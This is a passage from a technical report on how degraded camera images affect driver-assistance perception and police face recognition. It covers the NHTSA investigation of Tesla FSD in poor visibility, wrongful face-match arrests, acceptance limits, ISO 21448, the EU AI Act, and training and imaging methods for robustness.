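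Even the drop in ViP3D's score is uncertain, because the score recovered from 0.148 to 0.193 when the researchers also removed the detailed road map. Losing useful information should not help, so some of the difference may come from chance variation in training or from the component that replaced the map. For now, an assessor should test the particular system rather than assume that either design is more robust.

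### From the face detector to the human examiner

A face search can go wrong before any matching takes place. If the detector finds no face, the search should stop. If it finds a face but misplaces the eyes, the software aligns the face badly and compares the wrong parts of it. Placing one eye a pixel too high tilts the aligned face by about 0.6 degrees when the pupils are 100 pixels apart, but by almost 6 degrees when they are 10 pixels apart. Low resolution therefore makes alignment less accurate, in addition to removing detail.

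The matcher turns the badly aligned face into an embedding like any other, and a search without a threshold returns a full list of candidates, so the error is hidden from everyone downstream. The analyst sees sharp gallery photographs, all chosen because they resemble the probe, and must decide whether any shows the right person. Merino and colleagues quote American police guidance that calls this review "arguably the most important" step.

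The researchers tested how well untrained volunteers match faces. They chose difficult pairs to imitate a candidate list and gave the volunteers up to 15 seconds for each. An answer of "Yes" or "No" counted as 100% certainty, "Probably Yes" or "Probably Not" as 50%, and "Unsure" as 0%.

| Pixels between pupils | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | Correct overall | Average certainty |
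|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% |

Accuracy fell by almost half between 30 pixels and 5, but certainty fell by only about a tenth. "Unsure" apparently counted as a wrong answer, so 50% is not quite the chance level for comparison with the 35.9% accuracy at 5 pixels. Even so, many volunteers were wrong without realising it. Average certainty at 5 pixels was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of the answers were "Unsure". With 35.9% correct, at least 34.8% of all answers must have been a wrong "yes" or "no", firm or probable. The volunteers also answered faster on the smallest faces, in about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 at 30 pixels.

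Trained examiners may do better, but training cannot restore missing detail. Merino and colleagues cite an earlier test in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance images to 45–54% on the worst. They also cite forensic guidance that face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Even the easiest images in their experiment were well below that range.

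Low resolution can cause both the face recognition software and the human examiner to fail. The examiner is a weak second check on a low-resolution search because the same missing detail affects both decisions, and the software has already selected the people most likely to be confused with the suspect. An assessor should test the two together by giving examiners real candidate lists from degraded probe images, including lists that omit the right person, and recording how often the examiners correctly choose nobody.

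### What a test loses by bypassing the face detector

Many tests of face matchers skip the step where the detector can reject an image. They do this in two ways, which affect the results differently.

A tester can locate the face in the clean image and reuse that position after adding the corruption, as Kang and colleagues did for their open models. This is a fair test of the matcher alone, but not of the complete product.

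The other way is to force the software to continue when it finds no face. It may then treat the whole image, or a badly placed crop, as a face. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 heavily blurred probes of people who are not in the gallery, and in normal use the detector would reject 600 of them, ending those searches with no candidates. If the tester overrides the rejections and the search has no threshold, all 1,000 searches return a list of strangers, which overstates the number of false leads. With a strict threshold, forced searches for people who are enrolled mostly add misses, and the tester may blame the matcher for failures that began in the detector. The results of Cuellar and colleagues therefore depend partly on how their detector setting treated images in which it found no face.

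In both cases, the test no longer measures whether the detector rejects the right images. Rejection protects people from being named from an unusable probe, but it also stops some searches that would have succeeded. The report should give the share of probes rejected, the error rates for those accepted, and the outcome for all probes together. If analysts sometimes mark the eyes by hand after a rejection, the assessor should test that procedure separately, because it puts rejected images back into the search.

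## Judging the consequences in driving and in surveillance

The same loss of accuracy can be a nuisance in one system and fatal in another. To judge how serious it is, an assessor needs to know how long people have to react, what harm a miss and a false alarm would each cause and to whom, who can correct the error, and whether anyone will discover it. In surveillance, the answers depend on how the police use the software. A live watchlist system compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, while a search after a crime compares one recorded face with a large gallery.

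| | Driving | Live watchlist | Search after a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds or less | Until the person walks away | Days or weeks |
| Cost of a miss | A collision | A wanted person passes unnoticed | A lost lead |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless braking, perhaps a rear-end collision | A stop and questioning | Arrest and jail |
| Who is harmed | The car's occupants and other road users | A passer-by | Someone who may never have been near the crime |
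| Who can correct it | The driver, if warned in time | The officer on the street | Analyst, detective, prosecutor, court |
| Is it discovered? | Crashes usually are, near misses seldom | False alerts often, misses almost never | Often only if the suspect can prove an alibi |

Driving and surveillance differ most in how much time there is to respond. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, its driver needs 2.5 seconds to react to a warning, and the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The car covers 75 metres before the driver brakes and another 75 metres while stopping. If the warning comes 30 metres from an obstacle, which is one second away at that speed, the car hits it at full speed. If the warning comes 105 metres away, or 3.5 seconds, the car still hits the obstacle at about 23 metres per second.

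Detectives have far more time than a driving system does. Studying a blurred still for longer doesn't add information to it, so the extra time helps only if they use it to gather evidence that doesn't depend on the face image.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented case of poor visibility in driving comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

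On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026, and lists nine crashes that together killed one person and injured another. The alleged defect is in the system that should detect when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough and warn the driver.

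In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, again with a missing or late warning. NHTSA found that in each of these additional crashes, FSD "also lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its ...". It is less clear whether that finding holds for all nine crashes.

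The same glare can cause FSD to lose track of the car ahead and, separately, to fail to warn the driver. A driver who sees the road clearly might still brake in time, but FSD has usually been braking for them, and without an alert they have little reason to expect that it won't this time. NHTSA wrote in its letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

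In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, the agency also asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over. The change matters for later crashes because a driver looking at the road may well miss a silent yellow message. It can't explain the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

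These documents are not enough to calculate a crash rate, which would require the distance driven in thick fog or dust with FSD engaged. Dividing the nine crashes by all 3.2 million vehicles would understate the risk, because most of those vehicles spend little time driving that way. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not separate out the distance driven in fog or dust.

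The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

A fault of this kind can take years to come to light. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving to cameras alone and introduced its degradation detection system. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

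The agency wrote that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. Newsday made a stronger claim, reporting that Tesla told regulators three of the crashes would not have happened. The agency's wording is safer to rely on, because an earlier warning may change a crash without preventing it. In either version, the update would have made no difference to the other six.

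### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla generally holds that the driver remains responsible. In a note in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, the company says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. Tesla did not immediately respond to a Bloomberg News request for comment on the March decision.

Tesla has also argued that its cameras have improved. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, by NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. This could help if the ISP loses the detail, since the raw readings may still distinguish a car from the bright sky behind it. It cannot help with saturated pixels, or with fog or dust between the camera and the car ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and for its view of whether the capability would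 have improved detection in each crash.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the decision to remove radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk accepted in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no suitable radar existed at the time. He said ordinary radar added more noise than information and made the car less safe. That could be true on average even if radar made the car safer in fog. If radar caused needless braking on clear days and detected stopped cars on foggy ones, the average would depend mostly on the clear days, because there are more of them.

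The agency has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek, whose coverage is openly critical of Tesla, infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would have caught what the cameras missed, but the title alone isn't enough to show that.

The investigation also covers Tesla's public statements, because they affect how closely drivers watch the road. The letter lists 15 examples from Tesla and Musk. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a video post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each example implies more capability than the system has.

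The answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the detailed crash data, the history of design changes and the material on radar. By early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall and the investigation appears to have remained open, so the defect is still an allegation. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

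Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more deadly US crashes in which one of Tesla's driving systems was engaged. They also raise the problem of redactions in the federal records, which limit what outsiders can learn about such crashes. These three should not be added to the nine without evidence about visibility.

### What a false alarm costs on the road

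A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can surprise the driver behind. In 2022 NHTSA began examining reports that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly. It closed that inquiry, which covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026, the same day it sent its letter about FSD. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The case illustrates how a regulator weighs false alarms, but it is not evidence about image corruption.

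The same confidence threshold usually affects both misses and false alarms. Suppose a car encounters a stopped vehicle in glare once every 5,000 kilometres and fails to detect 10% of them. Over a million kilometres, it misses 20 of 200 such vehicles, and it also brakes hard for nothing 100 times. A lower threshold cuts the misses to 10 but raises the needless braking to 1,000 events. Because this change avoids 10 misses but adds 900 false alarms, it reduces total harm only if an average miss is more than 90 times as harmful as an average false alarm.

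That ratio may well be above 90 on a motorway, where missing a stopped vehicle can kill and most needless braking only annoys the driver. It could be lower in dense fast traffic. Drivers also switch off systems that annoy them, and so lose the protection.

NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off between false and missed detections. In one request, it asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and about the effect on missed detections. An assessor should ask a supplier for the same information, since an update may make the ride smoother by ignoring faint objects.

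### Live watchlists and the base rate

In a live watchlist system, nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list. Even a low false alert rate can therefore produce more wrong alerts than right ones. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the list, D the share of those people the system detects, and F the share of everyone else it wrongly flags:

share of alerts that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

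If 100,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, a system with a detection rate D of 80% and a false alert rate F of 0.1% gives 8 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 7.4% of its alerts are correct. If image degradation halves the detection rate and false alerts stay the same, the system gives only 4 correct alerts, and the share falls to about 3.8%.

| Condition | Listed people found | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
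|---|---|---|---|
| Good images | 8 of 10 | 100 | 7.4% |
| Degraded, false alerts unchanged | 4 of 10 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Degraded, false alerts also halved | 4 of 10 | 50 | 7.4% |
| Degraded, threshold lowered to find 8 again | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.6% |

The third row is realistic because, with a fixed threshold, blur tends to reduce false alerts as well as detections. An officer would notice nothing wrong because the alerts are as reliable as before, but the system now misses six listed people instead of two. The 500 false alerts in the last row are an assumption, but lowering the threshold to make up for a bad camera certainly increases false alerts. This shifts the burden from the police, who would otherwise miss more listed people, to passers-by, who are wrongly flagged more often.

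Real systems can have false alert rates far below 0.1%. In its 2025 annual report on live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police in London reported scanning about 3.1 million faces in a year, with about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, which in the example above would mean fewer than one false alert alongside eight correct ones. The London watchlists also seem to have matched a larger share of the people passing than in the example, at roughly 66 per 100,000.

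These figures are good evidence that live systems need not overwhelm officers with false alerts. They do not include the number of listed people who walked past undetected, and poor images would do most of their harm by causing such misses. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few for a precise comparison but enough to require a larger test.

A false alert can be corrected on the spot if the officer treats it as a reason to check. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Officers held Thompson for up to half an hour and asked for fingerprints before accepting proof of identity. This was a much smaller harm than a night in jail, but Thompson still had to prove that the alert was wrong.

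### Wrongful arrests after a face search

When police make a wrongful arrest after a face recognition search, the image, the algorithm and the police procedure may all have contributed. The cases below differ in how much is on the public record about each factor.

The image and the algorithms were both at fault in the Robert Williams case in Detroit. A poor probe image led two face recognition engines to a single low-ranked match, an expired licence photo of Williams. But police procedure turned this weak lead into an arrest. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

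**Porcha Woodruff, Detroit.** In February 2023, police arrested Woodruff for a carjacking after running a face recognition search on an image from a petrol station video. The search returned her 2015 arrest photo, a detective put it in a line-up, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the woman in the video as pregnant. The footage may have contributed to the false match, but looking at Woodruff before arresting her should have been enough to stop the police.

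In the 2019 case of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, the probe was the photo on a false driving licence that a shoplifting suspect had handed over. Parks was about 30 miles away at the time of the crime and spent ten days in jail. A licence portrait is normally far clearer than a surveillance still, so the case suggests that poor image quality does not explain every false match. In a large enough gallery, a clear photo of one man can match another who resembles him.

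Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search that flagged Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a 93% match. Two witnesses then picked Dillon's picture from a photo line-up. Officers arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Without the probe image's resolution and the full candidate list, outsiders cannot tell how much the image contributed. The procedural fault is clearer, because a 93% similarity score does not mean a 93% chance of guilt.

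**Willie Lynch, Jacksonville.** An earlier case from the same city involves a disputed conviction, not an established wrongful arrest. In 2015 an undercover officer photographed a drug seller with a mobile phone while pretending to take a call. An analyst ran a face recognition search with the picture and sent Lynch's name to the detectives. Lynch maintained that they had the wrong man. The defence never received the photographs of the other candidates, so it could not test the search properly. A Florida appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018 without settling whether the search was reliable.

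In several of these cases, police treated a line-up as confirmation of the search. Such a line-up is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the software has already picked someone who resembles the offender. Suppose a lead has a 50% chance of being right, and a witness would pick the true offender 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the chance to only 60%. Suppose instead that police check phone records, which would place the true offender near the scene 90% of the time and an innocent person 5% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the chance to about 95%.

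The figures are invented, but the strength of any evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the suspect is guilty than if the software has found a lookalike. A second examiner who studies the same still image adds little, because the examiner would be almost as likely to agree with the match if the suspect were a lookalike.

Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been. The known cases came to light because the suspect had an alibi, a lawyer or an obvious physical difference from the offender. A suspect with none of these may plead guilty to a minor charge, and the mistaken arrest is then recorded as a solved crime.

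### The case for regulated police use

Face searches also help to solve crimes. After the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, the man in custody would not give his name, and police identified him with a face search. They controlled the camera, had the man in front of them and had plenty of other evidence, so an error would have been easy to detect. The Metropolitan Police credits its live cameras with more than 900 arrests in the year covered by the figures above.

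Supporters also point out that police would otherwise rely on witnesses and on officers' memories, both of which are often wrong. Cuellar and colleagues make a similar argument in comparing face recognition with traditional forensic methods. The argument is persuasive when images are clear and thresholds are strict. But when a face has only 5 pixels between the pupils, neither the software nor a person is reliable, and it may be better to look for other evidence.

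The strongest model for regulation is the June 2024 settlement of the Williams case. It bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face recognition result alone. They also may not put someone in a photo line-up based on a search result unless other evidence links that person to the crime. The police agreed to train officers and review past cases as well. These rules address the point where the known cases went wrong, and they would protect people even if the software never improved.

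Regulation works only if police follow it. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many forces already told officers to treat a match only as a lead. Critics conclude that a ban is safer than a rule that officers ignore. A middle course is to require police to record the original image, its quality, the threshold, the full candidate list and the other evidence, and to give all of it to the defence, so that compliance can be checked.

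### Turning consequences into acceptance limits

An acceptance limit is the worst result at which a system may still be used. To set one, the assessor starts from the tolerable harm and works back through the pipeline to the error rate allowed for the component under test.

Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious collision with a stopped vehicle in fog per 100 million kilometres of driving. If 1% of the driving is in fog, and a car in fog meets a stopped vehicle in its lane every 10,000 kilometres, those 100 million kilometres include 100 such encounters. To stay within the developer's limit, the car and its driver together can fail in only one of them.

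The acceptable failure rate for the car alone depends on how many collisions the driver can prevent. If timely warnings let drivers avoid nine out of ten collisions that the car would otherwise cause, the car can be allowed to miss up to 10% of stopped vehicles. If the warnings come late and drivers avoid only half, that limit falls to 2%. A developer who makes an alert quieter should therefore tighten the limit on missed detections.

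The limit then determines how large the test must be. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the car needs 29 encounters without a miss, and to show that it is below 2%, it needs 149. The encounters have to be independent, so a hundred frames from one fog bank count as little more than one encounter.

Next the assessor compares the limit with the results at each severity level. Suppose the car misses 1% of stopped vehicles at a visibility of 200 metres, 4% at 100 metres and 15% at 50 metres. With a limit of 10%, it may drive normally when visibility is at least 100 metres. With a limit of 2%, only the 200-metre result is good enough. In fog thicker than the limit allows, the car must slow down or hand over to the driver early.

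The limit can also include a maximum speed. If fog prevents the car from detecting an obstacle until it is 50 metres away, and the car starts braking half a second later at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from at most about 78 kilometres per hour. If the driver has to brake instead and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the maximum falls to about 49 kilometres per hour.

For a live watchlist, a police force might require at least half the alerts to be right. If 10 of 100,000 passers-by are on the list and the system detects 8 of them, the force can accept 8 false alerts, a rate of 0.008%. Proving that the system meets this limit would take a test on about 37,500 passers-by who are not on the list, with no false alerts. If detection halves on winter evenings, the limit drops to 0.004% and the test needs twice as many people. The force also needs a separate limit on misses, because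 a system that almost never gives an alert could meet the limit on false alerts.

For searches after a crime, the most practical limit is a minimum probe quality. A police force might want nine out of ten names it passes to detectives to be correct, while expecting only a tenth of the people it searches for to be enrolled. In the mugshot results of Pangelinan and colleagues, sharp probes with a fixed threshold meet this standard, but faces of 14 × 14 pixels do not, even when ten matchers agree. The force should refuse to search with such images, or at least withhold the names. Limits should also apply to each demographic group separately.

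All these calculations depend on estimates of exposure and human behaviour that may be several times too high or too low. The assessor should write down the estimates, vary them, and see whether the decision changes.

### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers conditions such as fog that make a working camera ineffective, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

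Under the standard, a developer describes what the system should do, identifies hazardous behaviour, and looks for the triggering conditions that could cause it. A low sun is a triggering condition if it can make a car fail to detect the vehicle ahead. The developer sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, improves the design or restricts its use, and then tests the result.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Tests with chosen levels of fog or glare cover known hazards. Unknown hazards require other methods, such as long drives on varied roads and searches through random combinations of conditions. The aim is to make both groups of hazardous scenarios small enough, and to keep monitoring after release because drivers will meet combinations that nobody listed.

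ISO 21448 sets no general figure for the acceptable number of collisions or missed pedestrians, so the developer has to justify one, for instance by comparison with careful human drivers. A claim that a car "complies with ISO 21448" is incomplete without the acceptance criteria and evidence that the car meets them. Readers could use the questions NHTSA put to Tesla as a checklist for such a claim. They covered detection distances in fog and glare, the delay before each alert, and the misuse that Tesla had considered.

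### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats police face recognition very differently from cars. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it first.

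The Act classifies any remote face identification it permits, live or after the event, as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, and make the system resilient to errors and faults. They must also test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The Act does not specify a maximum error rate or a blur level, so the acceptance limits described above would have to supply them.

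Two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police if this requirement is deemed disproportionate. For searches after a crime, police may not rely on the software's output alone for a decision that harms someone. The Detroit rule is similar, but its wording gives better protection, because police might formally satisfy this one with a line-up built on the search result.

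Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including remote face identification, and the later one to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment did not delay the ban on live face identification by police.

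Cars are regulated products, but the AI Act's high-risk duties that take effect for such products in 2028 will not apply directly to carmakers. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing type-approval law, under which authorities approve a model before sale. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules on AI safety components. An assessor of a car's camera system should therefore use the type-approval rules and ISO 21448, while an assessor of a police face search should use the AI Act and the national law on police powers.

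## Making the models and the sensor set more robust

If a system does not meet its acceptance limits, the developer can change how the camera captures images, how software processes them, how the model learns, or which sensors the system uses. Fixes early in the pipeline help every later stage, and later stages cannot recover light that the sensor never recorded.

### Better exposure and a clean lens

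Ordinary automatic exposure aims for a suitable average brightness, so a bright sky can leave a pedestrian in the shade almost black. An alternative is to choose the settings that most help the detector. In *JOCA*, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) trained a small network that uses each frame to set the exposure time and gain for the next. The network could not learn directly from the simulator how a longer exposure would blur the image, so during training they tried four nearby settings and steered the network towards the one that gave the best detections.

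Researchers designed a camera's position, lens and sensor together. With normal noise and blur, their design scored 0.325 mAP in simulated driving, against 0.318 for the best alternative. The lead was larger at the strongest blur setting (0.303 against 0.271) and the strongest noise setting (0.289 against 0.276). Because the alternatives used different hardware, better exposure control explains only part of the gain. The small differences should be treated with caution, since the new design scored slightly higher with the strongest blur than with a milder one.

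*ADEPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that estimates depth from a single camera. Software scores each image by how useful it is to the model, then uses recent scores to choose the next exposure and gain. This suits a moving camera better than Lens, which chooses among several shots of a nearly static scene. But all these controllers react to earlier images, so the first frames after a tunnel can still come out white.

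*TiledSoilingNet* (2020) notes that cleaning can fix a dirty lens but not bad weather. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a car system that sprays warm water on the lens, which also clears ice, but someone has to refill its tank. The spray can also leave drops behind. In the panoptic segmentation test described earlier, drops did far more damage than mud, so an assessor should measure performance in the seconds after a wash as well as on the final clean image.

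### An ISP tuned for the model

An image signal processor (ISP) smooths and sharpens images to suit viewers, and usually compresses their brightness range too. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 brightness levels, but an ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 per colour. *Dark-ISP* (2025) argues that this compression, along with noise from the processing, makes finished images much less useful for detection in low light.

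Developers can tune the settings of the image signal processor (ISP), replace it with a learned one, or give the detector raw data. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. It replaces the detector's first layer with a small module that estimates which parts of the image are bright or dark. The module then gives more weight to green in dark areas, where it usually keeps more detail, and to red and blue in bright areas, where they are less likely to saturate.

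The table shows the mAP, in per cent, of the detector Cascade R-CNN on real photographs.

| Condition | Finished camera images | Raw data with ILLRAW |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Low light | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Rain | 15.7 | 23.3 |
| Fog | 14.4 | 18.4 |

ILLRAW improved detection in every condition, but the detector lost about 31% of its normal score in fog both with and without it. In rain, the relative loss fell from 25% to 13%. About one point of the overall gain came from pretraining on simulated raw images.

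In one example, an image signal processor (ISP) produced an image with better colours and sharper edges, but the detector missed most small objects in it, including traffic lights. Two other ISPs brightened the scene but caused the detector to mistake trees for traffic cones.

An image signal processor (ISP) that helps one detector can harm another. Two learned ISPs, RAOD and RAW-Adapter, improved Cascade R-CNN by 3.0 and 1.8 points over plain raw data. With Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, they scored 17.2 and 18.0, below the 20.5 for plain raw data. Developers therefore need to retest the ISP whenever they change the detector.

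ILLRAW reduced speed only slightly, from 40.8 to 38.1 frames per second on a graphics card. Collecting raw training data is the bigger drawback. Surveillance operators still need an ordinary image for human review, so the camera may have to produce two outputs.

### Repairing the image before recognition

A restoration network is trained to turn a damaged image into a clean one before the perception model processes it. Several models can use the same repaired image without being retrained.

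In *DriveGuard*, Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides tested image repair on road scenes with DeepLabv3, an older segmentation network. Their software compresses an image into a smaller set of features and rebuilds it from them. They trained it on pairs of damaged and clean images, but used a clean input in every fourth case so that it would learn to leave good images alone. The best version also used the previous frame, which let it recover areas hidden by lines or blank patches.

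On simulated scenes, that version kept the segmentation network's pixel accuracy on clean images at 74.9%, the same as without restoration. Pixel accuracy averaged 67.9% across all noise levels. The average IoU was much lower, at 0.302. The training included the same kinds of damage as the test.

Better image quality did not always improve segmentation. Papachristodoulou and colleagues trained one version of the network to minimise squared pixel error and another to preserve local structure. The first had a higher signal-to-noise score (28.6 decibels against 28.2), but the second had a higher IoU (0.257 against 0.243). The comparison is not exact, because the signal-to-noise scores covered both real street photographs and simulated images, while the IoU scores covered only simulated ones.

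For example, suppose blur makes it impossible to tell which of two neighbouring columns contains a thin black pole, where the pole has a brightness of 0 and the background 100. If the software picks one column, it is right half the time and otherwise gets two pixels per row wrong by 100, so the total squared error per row averages 10,000. If it makes both columns grey at 50, the error is always 5,000. This halves the error, but turns the pole into a faint smear that a detector may miss.

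Training for sharp, realistic images causes the opposite problem. The software draws a convincing pole in one column and is wrong half the time.

Enlarging a low-resolution face image can lead a recognition system to identify the wrong person. A greyscale face of 14 × 14 pixels contains 196 values, and a version enlarged to 112 × 112 contains 12,544. The software has to estimate the added detail from patterns in its training faces, and many different people could have produced the same 196 values. The result may be a sharp image of a face that doesn't exist, or one that resembles someone else in the gallery.

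An examiner looking at a sharp, restored portrait also can't see how blurred the original was. Police should therefore not treat a restored face as evidence of what someone looks like. If they use one at all, they should keep the original beside it and test the complete procedure on people who are not in the gallery.

### Training on altered images

Developers can also train the model on corrupted images instead of correcting the input. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (Kamann et al., 2020) lists the drawbacks of doing this directly: training takes longer, the model may adapt only to the chosen corruptions, clean accuracy can fall, and nobody can list every corruption in advance. Several methods therefore alter the training images in more general ways.

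AugMix, from 2019, puts copies of an image through short random chains of operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of tones. It then averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original. Training also rewards the model for giving similar predictions for the original and its altered versions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AugMix cut the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 75.7% to 76.2%.

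Painting-by-Numbers is designed for segmentation. It uses the training labels to paint every class in a random flat colour, then blends this painting with the photograph:

blended image = α × painting + (1 − α) × photograph

With α = 0.7, a difference of 10 brightness levels between two patches of asphalt shrinks to 3, while the border between road and pavement usually remains visible, so the network can rely less on texture and must learn more from shape. Kamann and colleagues altered half the images in each training batch, which increased training time by only 2.5%.

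The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ with two backbones on clean and corrupted Cityscapes images. The scores on corrupted images are averages over severity levels, excluding the strongest noise.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | Xception-41 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 → 0.761 | 0.778 → 0.785 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.107 → 0.357 | 0.279 → 0.469 |
| Brightness | 0.598 → 0.688 | 0.636 → 0.734 |
| Fog | 0.562 → 0.610 | 0.576 → 0.657 |
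| Motion blur | 0.571 → 0.581 | 0.616 → 0.655 |
| Defocus | 0.552 → 0.535 | 0.549 → 0.542 |
| Snow | 0.129 → 0.106 | 0.182 → 0.193 |
| JPEG compression | 0.234 → 0.213 | 0.385 → 0.157 |

The gains under noise are large, but the Gaussian noise row is a less independent test because the team also used Gaussian noise to choose the range of α. Blur smears outlines, so a network that relies on shape gains little under blur. JPEG compression adds false outlines, and Xception-41 lost more than half its score under compression. A developer who adopted Painting-by-Numbers for a noisy camera with heavy compression could easily make the system worse.

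### Suppress and Diversify

Yang and colleagues changed the network's filters during training. Each filter in the first stage looks for a simple pattern, such as an edge. They compared how much a filter's output changed under corruption with how much the image itself changed:

sensitivity = size of the change in the filter's output / size of the change in the image

A model that kept only the less sensitive half of its first-layer filters lost less accuracy under corruption than one that kept only the more sensitive half.

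Suppress and Diversify searches for a stable set of filters early in training. It keeps the best half and replaces the rest with copies of that half, altered by shuffling the colour channels and flipping or transposing the filters. Training then continues normally. The extra steps take well under a second per training pass, and the finished network runs no slower.

The table compares mIoU before and after on clean Cityscapes images, synthetically corrupted versions of those images, and real bad-weather and night scenes from ACDC.

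| Model | Clean | Cityscapes-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.786 → 0.779 | 0.362 → 0.392 | 0.430 → 0.431 |
| PSPNet | 0.772 → 0.763 | 0.343 → 0.378 | 0.392 → 0.408 |
| Mask2Former | 0.793 → 0.773 | 0.408 → 0.471 | 0.471 → 0.469 |
| CCNet | 0.789 → 0.780 | 0.340 → 0.380 | 0.415 → 0.412 |
| DANet | 0.780 → 0.777 | 0.345 → 0.385 | 0.401 → 0.402 |
| GCNet | 0.768 → 0.765 | 0.331 → 0.366 | 0.363 → 0.401 |

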